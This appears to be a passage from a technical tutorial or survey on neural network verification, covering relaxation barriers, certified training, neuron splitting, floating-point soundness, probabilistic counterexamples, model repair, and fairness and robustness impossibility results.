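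The limit for networks with one hidden layer is more serious. Suppose that points lie two units apart with labels alternating between 1 and −1, and that the network must output the exact label at each point. With ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, intervals cannot prove for any such network that the sign is correct within a radius of α around every point. For a radius of 0.1, a tenth of the distance from a point to the midpoint between neighbors, the proof fails with as few as 25 points, even though a network with one hidden layer can be robust around all of them.

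These impossibility results apply to activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. A network that used the absolute value instead could compute the two-ReLU example as |x1 − x2|, with exact interval bounds. In preliminary experiments, however, Mirman and colleagues found that such activations made neither training nor proofs easier.

### A barrier for linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of some dependencies, and in the two-ReLU example it gives the exact maximum of 0.5 on the box above. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied the limits of all methods that enclose each nonlinear layer separately in a convex region, including interval arithmetic, CROWN and DeepPoly. For an undecided ReLU, the tightest such region is the triangle between the two lower lines, 0 and z, and the upper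 line. None of these methods can give better bounds than one that uses the tightest region at every layer.

Salman and colleagues also proved that methods based on the dual problem, a companion problem whose solutions bound the original one, reach the same limit. The theorem assumes that the input region is convex and that the nonlinear functions in a layer act on separate inputs, as ReLUs do.

The maximum of two inputs shows what the triangle misses. A network can compute it as

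max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

On the unit square, the upper line gives an upper bound of (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which equals 1.5 at the corner (1, 1), where the true value is 1. Rewriting the network cannot completely fix this. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) reports that no finite ReLU network can represent this function precisely under the triangle relaxation.

Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best possible layer-by-layer bounds for networks that classify digits and small photographs. The results were only slightly better than those of a much faster existing method. The smallest harmful disturbance an attack could find was typically 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest disturbance the fast method could prove harmless, and the optimal bounds closed little of this gap.

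The barrier applies only to methods that treat layers separately and do not split the problem. Multi-neuron relaxations, analysed in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), enclose a group of ReLUs jointly and so keep some of the dependence between them. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier with a tighter enclosure of single neurons. Branch and bound also avoids it, because a ReLU needs no approximation once the program has fixed it as active or inactive. Salman and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to add search to bound propagation rather than abandon it.

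### Training networks to suit the bounds

Developers can also leave the bounds loose and train the network so that the looseness does little harm, as Gowal and colleagues did in 2018. Researchers call this certified training and usually measure its success by certified accuracy, which is 100% minus the verified error rate.

Newer methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered. SABR computes intervals only on a small box around the altered image, while MTL-IBP adds a weighted interval term to the ordinary adversarial loss. Their training losses are not guaranteed to bound the worst-case loss, but the final proofs are still valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

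Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) describe a recent version in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They first train a "teacher" by adversarial training alone. A "student" of the same design then learns to give the teacher's scores for the original image even when it sees an altered one, while an interval term keeps its bounds tight. They report these results:

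| Images | Largest change per pixel | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student withstands attacks | Student's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

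The teachers withstand attacks about as well as the students, or better, but for each teacher, α,β-CROWN failed to verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. The students' certified accuracy is within 3.4 percentage points of the share of images that withstand attacks, so the verifier leaves few cases undecided. Certified training has almost eliminated the imprecision on the student networks, but on CIFAR-10 it lowers ordinary accuracy by between 9 and 20 percentage points. The full loss is larger, because making the teachers robust had already reduced their accuracy. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 95%.

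On CIFAR-10, progress has been greater for small input changes than for large ones. With changes of up to 2/255, certified accuracy is 9 points higher than with plain interval training in the same comparison, and ordinary accuracy is nearly 12 points higher. With changes of up to 8/255, certified accuracy has risen only from the 32.04% of Gowal and colleagues in 2018 to 35.84%. A network called SortNet reaches 40.39%, but it replaces ReLUs with a special architecture whose output can never change faster than its input.

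Even these figures may overstate how well the methods perform. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) criticise the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images. When they chose settings on separate images, every method they compared did worse on CIFAR-10. They also searched for the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, and found that older methods, once well tuned, could nearly match newer ones at 8/255.

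Verifying a network trained for tight bounds can still take a lot of computation. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing the ranking of the methods.

Later work supports Gowal and colleagues' finding that looser bounds can train better networks than tighter ones. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the training loss less continuous and harder to optimise. Another explanation is that a network can score well under interval analysis only if it becomes easy to bound precisely with intervals, and training with tighter relaxations encourages this less. Giving the interval term too much weight is harmful, however. As Melis and colleagues reduced its weight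 on TinyImageNet, ordinary accuracy rose throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

When a network is already trained, a verifier has to split the problem, and splitting on the inputs scales badly. Halving each input's range just once produces 2^d boxes for a network with d inputs. That is 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, about a billion for 30 inputs, and about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

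A program does not have to split the range of every input, but for images, splitting only a few barely tightens the bounds. If the output is the average of 784 pixels, halving the range of one pixel narrows the output range by less than 0.1%.

Wang and Tsiotras's tool, BaB-prob, instead splits on whether the input to a ReLU is negative. The number of branches then depends on how many ReLUs are undecided, not directly on the number of pixels. On the two-ReLU network with uniform inputs, these branches are the linear regions that SpaceScanner follows, so BaB-prob can also reach the exact probability of 0.75.

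The tool has two versions. One works through the layers in order, so it never has to approximate the input to the ReLU it splits. The other scores the undecided ReLUs by how much splitting each one should improve the bounds, and skips those whose sign would remain too uncertain.

Wang and Tsiotras compared both versions with the input-splitting algorithm of Boetius and colleagues. The task was to decide whether a network keeps the required output with probability at least 0.95 when small, normally distributed noise disturbs its input. Each tool had two minutes per problem. These are the shares of problems solved on networks from the 2025 competition:

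| Group of networks | Inputs | Input splitting | BaB-prob, in layer order | BaB-prob, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 100% | 95.00% | 81.67% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92.47% | 48.39% | 47.85% |
| Control tasks | 2–5 | 91.67% | 100% | 100% |
| SafeNLP (text) | 30 | 41.50% | 99.07% | 99.79% |
| Collins (convolutional) | 400–800 | 93.55% | 95.16% | 96.77% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 18.75% | 100% | 96.25% |
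| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 7.00% | 52.00% | 57.00% |

Input splitting is clearly better on ACAS Xu, and neuron splitting is better on most networks with larger inputs. But the number of inputs is not the only factor. Both approaches did well on the Collins networks, probably because most of those problems are easy. A method that computes linear bounds once and never splits solved 92% of them.

Splitting on neurons makes the work grow with the number of ReLUs instead of the number of inputs. On digit classifiers with two layers of 256 neurons, both versions of BaB-prob solved every problem. With ten layers of 1,024 neurons, the version that works in layer order solved 57% and the other solved 20%.

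The results are also less certain, because the branches are not boxes and Wang and Tsiotras had to estimate their probabilities by sampling. Their soundness proof assumes exact probabilities, so the verdicts in the experiments are statistical, with a confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems. An engineer who accepts this confidence level could also sample the network directly and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. For a threshold of 0.95, direct sampling is likely to be faster unless the true probability is very close to 0.95. BaB-prob shows that neuron splitting works for probabilistic specifications, but it has not yet produced certain bounds for images.

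### Rounding in the network that runs

The proofs so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. A computer usually runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right as 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

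Rounding can affect both the verifier's calculation and the network's. Interval arithmetic handles the verifier's own errors well, because a program can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. MILP solvers usually lack this protection. Even a correct proof about real numbers may not hold for the deployed network, because the network's calculations are also rounded.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found images for which an exact MILP verifier claimed that no small disturbance could change an ordinary trained network's label, although the running network gave a different label for a permitted disturbance. They also showed that someone who controls a network's design and weights can make CROWN give a false guarantee. They recommend that verifiers model rounding in both their own calculations and the network's.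 Alternatively, developers can use networks that compute with whole numbers, so that the network in the proof is the same as the one that runs. This favours binarized networks, which SAT solvers handle well.

The problem is harder when the order of operations is unknown, as on parallel hardware that may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that intervals with careful rounding always contain the exact real-number result but may miss the result that a particular machine produces. They also tested several well-known verifiers on networks designed to behave differently once deployed, and misled all of them. A deployed network's behaviour can differ arbitrarily from what was proved, so adding a small safety margin to the specification does not solve the problem in general.

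*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a more reassuring picture of networks that nobody has tampered with. It studies a method that multiplies the size of the disturbance by a limit on how fast the network's scores can change, and certifies the label if the winning score leads by more than this product. Murray tested a formally verified program that uses this method on three ordinarily trained networks. At the usual disturbance sizes, a search found no counterexample for any certified test image. False certificates appeared only for disturbances of about two millionths or less. On deliberately altered networks, at least 0.25% to 7.9% of the certificates were false at the usual sizes.

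To address this, Murray computes a separate limit on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the permitted disturbance, and requires a correspondingly larger lead. The check still takes milliseconds per input and reduces certified accuracy only slightly on every model tested except the CIFAR-10 one, where measurements made before deployment recover most of the loss. In the same comparison, GPUPoly, a GPU verifier that uses bound propagation and also accounts for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the models because its allowance for rounding errors was so large. Reliable intervals can therefore be much looser than those in most published results.

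Small rounding errors matter less for probabilistic specifications than for universal ones, because they affect only inputs whose outputs are close to the threshold. If rounding changes the output of the two-ReLU network by at most 0.001, the violation rate for "at most 0.5" stays between about 0.249 and 0.251. The same error could violate a universal specification that holds with no margin. Neither kind of specification is safe if the rounding errors have no known limit. Sampling the deployed code, as ProCerDCL does, avoids the problem.

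Rounding also complicates the annual competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the input conditions exactly. If its output misses the output conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns full points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

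The competition can expose a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, so an error that all the tools share would go unnoticed. SoundnessBench instead tests verifiers on specifications already known to be false. A tool that reports a proof of one of them must contain an error, even if no other tool finds the counterexample.

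## What a failed check or a counterexample means

A verifier may fail to prove a specification because its bounds are too loose, because it has found an input that breaks the required property, or because the specification is false. One such input makes a universal specification false. A probabilistic specification can still be true when such inputs exist, and an engineer who overlooks this may repair a network that already meets its requirement.

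### Unknown, violating input, refutation

An inconclusive bound does not refute a specification, as branch and bound shows. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version for universal specifications. Each set of bounds gets a score, which is the smallest margin by which any output within the bounds satisfies the specification. A positive score is a proof. If the score is negative, the program splits on a ReLU and computes new scores. It answers "false" only if a score is still negative after every ReLU has been fixed.

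The two-ReLU network's output never exceeds 1.1, but the interval bound of 2 gives that specification a score of −0.9. A single split raises the score to 0.1. Ren and colleagues measured how scores change during the search in α,β-CROWN. On four of five networks, at least 97% of the search paths had a score that never fell, and on the fifth, 72% did. When a score is negative early in the search, it therefore makes sense to keep splitting rather than change the network.

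Probabilistic specifications need more care. With the grid of 256 boxes, the probability that the output is at most 0.5 lies between 0.71875 and 0.78125, which gives these verdicts:

| "The output is at most 0.5 ..." | Truth | Verdict from 256 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| for every input | false | refuted |
| with probability at least 0.7 | true | proved |
| with probability at least 0.74 | true | unknown |
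| with probability at least 0.76 | false | unknown |
| with probability at least 0.8 | false | refuted |

The input (1, 0) violates the property in every row, but it decides only the first row's specification. The user can't tell the two unknown verdicts apart, although one specification is true and the other is false. A grid of squares with side 1/64 is fine enough to decide both.

Sampling can also refute a probabilistic specification, with a stated chance of error. Suppose 250 of 1,000 draws violate the property. If the true probability of satisfying it were 0.8 or more, the chance of seeing at least that many violations would be at most 0.7%, by Hoeffding's inequality. The tester can reject "at least 0.8" with more than 99% confidence. The 250 points are only statistical evidence, because their combined probability under a uniform distribution is zero.

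### A set of inputs as the counterexample

A single violating input can refute some probabilistic specifications if we know how fast the output can change. The output of the two-ReLU network changes by at most the sum of the changes in its two inputs. At (1, 0) it exceeds the limit by 0.5, so it stays at or above the limit while each input moves by up to 0.25. These inputs form a box with probability 0.0625, so the network fails any specification that requires a probability above 0.9375. To refute "at least 0.8", we need to find a violating region with probability above 0.2.

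*Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) defines what counts as a counterexample when verifying a system that moves between states at random. If the requirement is, for example, "the system reaches an error state with probability at most 0.5", a counterexample is a set of paths to an error whose total probability exceeds 0.5. The paper calls a single path to an error *evidence*. A counterexample is minimal if no other has fewer paths, and a *smallest* counterexample is a minimal one with the highest total probability.

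In the paper's example, the five listed paths have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09. No two of them add up to more than 0.5. The first, second and fourth add up to 0.52 and form a minimal counterexample. The first three form the smallest counterexample, with a total of 0.55 (the paper prints 0.56).

The same definitions work for boxes. "At least 0.8" means that the violation rate is at most 0.2, and Han and colleagues convert lower limits into upper limits in the same way. The 56 bad boxes on the grid have a total probability of 56/256 = 0.21875, so they refute the specification. Any 52 of them are enough, with a total probability of 0.203125. With boxes of different sizes, such as those an SMT solver can fit into the two violating triangles, ten are enough.

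The survey *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) points out that probabilistic model checking does not produce counterexamples as a by-product, so finding them requires dedicated algorithms. Branch and bound has an advantage because it identifies the bad boxes while computing the upper bound on the probability, but the program must still save them. Boetius and colleagues note that their algorithm needs only the running totals, so an implementation that discards decided boxes would return "violated" and leave an engineer nothing to examine.

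Such a set of paths can be too large to understand. Han and colleagues studied a protocol in which several processes elect a leader. Each picks a number at random, and the highest number that only one process picked wins. If no number is unique, they pick again. With four processes and four numbers, 216 of the 256 possible choices elect a leader at once. By the formula in the paper, refuting the claim that the processes elect a leader with probability at most 0.99 takes about 250,000 paths. The researchers therefore write many paths as one expression, in which a symbol stands for any number of repetitions of a loop.

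*Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) adds that many of the paths have very low probability and that others are nearly identical, so an engineer learns little from reading more of them. It groups similar paths into "witnesses" and reports the total probability of each. For the two-ReLU network, the 56 boxes fall into two groups of 28, one in each corner. A shorter description is "x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.5, or x2 exceeds x1 by more than 0.5", with probability 0.125 for each part. Methods that follow linear regions produce such descriptions directly, which is an advantage of exact solvers for diagnosis.

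For demographic parity, a counterexample can consist of decisions that are all individually acceptable. In the earlier example, 40% of applicants are disadvantaged, and the verifier refutes the 0.8 ratio once it has shown that p1 is at most 0.123 and p3 is at least 0.237. The evidence is a set of disadvantaged applicants, with total probability 0.277, whom the network certainly rejects, and a set of advantaged applicants, with total probability 0.237, whom it certainly approves. An engineer could look through both sets without finding a wrong decision, because the fault is in how the two groups' approval rates compare.

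### Checking a reported counterexample

A checker can verify a violating input by running the network once. For a counterexample made of boxes, it has to bound the output on every box, confirm that the boxes don't overlap, and add up their probabilities under D.

Even a single run can be ambiguous when the output is close to the limit. Suppose the exact output is 0.500000001 and the upper limit is 0.5. In the usual 32-bit format, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.50000006, so correct rounding gives exactly 0.5 and hides the violation. Another program might add the same terms in a different order and get 0.50000006.

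Such cases led to the 2026 competition rules, which require a counterexample's input to meet its conditions exactly but allow the output to miss its conditions by up to 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers check this by running the network on the submitted input in a fixed environment, with specified software versions and a CPU instead of a GPU.

A counterexample is "correct" if this run violates the specification exactly, and "correct with tolerance" if the violation depends on the 0.0001 allowance. The allowance exists because a tool's own software may compute the output slightly differently. Both classes earn full points, but only a "correct" counterexample counts against a tool that reported a proof.

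Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The fixed environment makes the classification reproducible, but its output is rounded and may differ from the exact value that most proofs are about. Another version of the software could classify an extremely close case differently.

The results also show that supplying the input matters. The organisers count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together. The new tool Agate had 955 of these in the main track and no accepted counterexample, which suggests that many of its reported violations lacked usable evidence.

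### Fixing the model

After a genuine failure, an engineer can repair the model, the property or the assumed environment, as Wing's slides suggest. In 2020, Wing added the option of collecting new data for retraining. The right choice depends on why the check failed.

If the inputs are realistic and the property is reasonable, the model is at fault. The common remedy is to add the violating inputs to the training data, with correct outputs, and train again. A set of bad boxes helps here because the developer can draw many new examples from it, in proportion to their probability under D. DeepXplore, a testing tool that Wing presented in the talk, instead searches for inputs on which networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. In one case, a driving network handled a road image safely, but its output for a darker version of the image led to an accident.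 Kexin Pei and colleagues, who created the tool, also retrained networks on the inputs it found and raised their accuracy by up to 3%.

Retraining can move failures instead of removing them. Suppose a developer wants to correct the output of the two-ReLU network at (1, 0) and halves the weight on x1 in both neurons. The network then computes the distance between x1/2 and x2. Its output at (1, 0) is 0.5, as required, and the violating triangle in that corner is gone. But the area of the triangle at (0, 1) has grown from 0.125 to 0.25, so the violation rate is still 0.25. The point (0.4, 0.8), which used to give an acceptable output of 0.4, now gives 0.6. A developer who reran only the original counterexample would think the repair had worked.

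Halving only the weight that multiplies the first ReLU's output works better. It removes the failures near (1, 0) and makes nothing worse elsewhere. The violation rate falls to 0.125, so the network meets the "at least 0.8" specification, although (0, 1) is still a violating input. The repair is therefore sufficient if the network only has to meet that specification, but not if it must have no violating inputs.

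Some properties allow an exact repair without retraining. For an upper limit on the output y, the developer can add one more ReLU and return

y − ReLU(y − 0.5)

This equals y when y is at most 0.5, and 0.5 otherwise. It satisfies the universal specification and changes only the outputs that violated it. Such a guard works because the property gives an acceptable replacement. It doesn't help with a misread photograph, since no formula gives the right label. The guard can also hide a problem. If the output estimates a distance, a value cut off at 0.5 is within the limit but still wrong.

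Training on adversarial examples can also backfire, as Baluta and colleagues found with binarized networks. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, warn that such training has no formal guarantee and may leave a network open to new kinds of attack. After any repair, the developer therefore has to check the network against the whole specification again, and a tester who relies on sampling needs new samples.

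### Fixing the distribution

Sometimes the violating inputs can never occur. Suppose x1 and x2 in the two-ReLU example are readings from two sensors that measure the same temperature, and the sensors' design keeps the readings within 0.3 of each other. Every violation found under the uniform distribution then involves an impossible pair of readings. The network's violation rate is zero under any distribution that excludes such pairs, so the counterexample is evidence of an error in D, and the network needs no repair.

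A counterexample can also show that D is too narrow. Wing mentions a classifier that no longer recognises a stop sign after someone has added graffiti, and one that calls a harmless skin lesion malignant after someone has added noise to the image. Graffiti is common on real roads, so if D contains only clean signs, the engineer should extend it and collect photographs of defaced ones. Carefully chosen noise is very unlikely to appear by accident, so it belongs in the specification only if someone might tamper with the image.

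It helps to look for counterexamples among meaningful changes to an input. Tommaso Dreossi, Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, whose work on robustness Wing cites, describe a scene by features such as the time of day and the colour and position of each car. A program called a renderer turns these features into an image, and the search varies the features instead of the pixels. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, but a simple scene may need fewer than ten features. An engineer can also learn which photographs to collect from a failure such as "white car, 30 metres ahead, at dusk", but not from a pattern of altered pixels.

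Describing scenes by a few features could also make guaranteed bounds on probabilities more practical, since box methods have so far handled only eight or nine inputs. However, the verifier would have to bound the renderer together with the network, and a proof would cover only scenes the renderer can produce realistically.

Changing D is also an easy way to make a failed check pass. Suppose a developer declares that inputs from the lower-right quarter of the unit square do not occur. That quarter contains half of the violating area, so the violation rate among the remaining inputs is 0.125/0.75, or about 0.167, and "at least 0.8" becomes true without any change to the network. The exclusion is legitimate only if it rests on evidence about the inputs themselves, such as the design of the sensors, and not on the network's failures there.

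### Fixing the property: fairness

Some specifications are false for every realistic model because they combine incompatible requirements. The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives American judges a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. According to Wing's slides, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that such tools were almost twice as likely to flag black defendants by mistake as white defendants. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, defended the scores by a different standard, calibration. Scores are calibrated if, among people with the same score, the same share of each group reoffends and that share matches the score.

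Both sides can be right about the same scores. Suppose a tool gives everyone a risk of either 0.6 or 0.2, and consider 1,000 people in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Score 0.6 | 750, of whom 450 reoffend | 250, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Score 0.2 | 250, of whom 50 reoffend | 750, of whom 150 reoffend |
| High scores among those who do not reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

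The scores are perfectly calibrated, since in both groups 60% of people with a score of 0.6 reoffend and 20% of people with a score of 0.2 do. Yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get the high score in group A as in group B.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that no adjustment to the scores can fully remove this conflict. Their theorem concerns calibration together with two balance conditions. People who reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, a the average score of those who do, and b the average score of those who do not. In a calibrated group, the average score equals p, so

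p·a + (1 − p)·b = p

which rearranges to b = p(1 − a + b). If a and b are the same in both groups but p is different, the equation can hold for both only if b = 0 and a = 1. The tool would then have to predict every case perfectly. Apart from that, all three conditions can hold only if the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

When the rates differ, a verifier that checks all three conditions will therefore refute at least one of them for any imperfect model, and retraining will not help. People have to decide which condition matters more. Calibration matters to a judge who needs a score of 0.6 to mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care more about balance, which guards against a higher risk of detention because of others in the same group. These scores also fail demographic parity, because 75% of group A and 25% of group B get the high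 score. "Statistical parity" usually means this last requirement, although Wing's slides use the term for Northpointe's position.

### Fixing the property: robustness

Robustness requirements can also be impossible to meet. Suppose the input is one number, spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the correct label is A below 1 and B above it. Without an attacker, a classifier that switches labels at 1 is always right. Now suppose an attacker can move each input by up to 0.1. For any x between 0.8 and 1, the attacker can move both x and x + 0.2 to x + 0.1. The two inputs have different correct labels, but a classifier must give them the same label there, so it gets at least one wrong. These pairs make up 20% of all inputs, and any classifier fails on at least half of those inputs, so none can withstand the attacker on more than 90% of all inputs.

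Zhang and Sun study this limit for real data. They build on the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach when the same input may belong to more than one class. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. Requiring robustness in effect blurs each class over the permitted disturbances, so neighbouring classes overlap more and the unavoidable error grows.

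For CIFAR-10, they calculate that certified accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%. The best methods had improved from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and Melis and colleagues report 65.08% for changes of up to 2/255. If the limit is right, a specification that demands 70% under these conditions is false for every network, and engineers should reduce the disturbance or the required percentage.

The exact limit is uncertain because researchers don't know the true distribution of photographs and labels and have to estimate the overlap between classes from the available data. A better estimate could raise or lower the limit. Results approaching 67% are consistent with the current estimate, but they would also be consistent with a higher limit that methods have not yet reached.

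Probabilistic robustness is easier to satisfy than robustness to every disturbance, because it allows a small share of the disturbances around an input to cause errors. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that overlapping classes limit this version too, but that the limit corresponds to a much smaller neighbourhood around each input. Allowing a small share of errors can therefore make an impossible requirement achievable, but it leaves some harmful disturbances for an attacker to find.

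### Rare failures: noise or an opening

Suppose a spam filter satisfies its probabilistic specification and misses only one spam message in 10,000. An engineer can reasonably treat a single missed message as noise. Some messages are ambiguous even to people, and retraining to catch this one might let others through or block legitimate mail. The specification sets an acceptable failure rate, and one example doesn't show that the filter exceeds it.

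A spammer can exploit the same message. Zhang and Sun note that deleting one unimportant word, such as "just", can be enough to get spam past a filter. Once a spammer has found a version that works, they can send a million copies and the filter will miss all of them. The filter's violation rate is still one in 10,000 under the old distribution D, but the spammer has changed the distribution of messages it receives.

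The violation rate gives a rough idea of how long an unsophisticated attack would take. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, an attacker who tries independent random inputs from D needs 10,000 attempts on average to find a failure, or about 100 days if the system allows 100 attempts a day. An attacker who can examine the network's weights, or who learns from each failed attempt, may need far fewer. A limit on attempts also gives no protection if attackers can copy and share one successful input.

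For a system without attackers, the decision depends on how often people use it and how much harm each failure does. At a million uses a day, a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 100 failures daily. That may be acceptable for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but not for one that sets medicine doses. For the medical program, the engineer should examine even a single realistic counterexample, because it may represent a group of patients for whom the violation rate is much higher than average.
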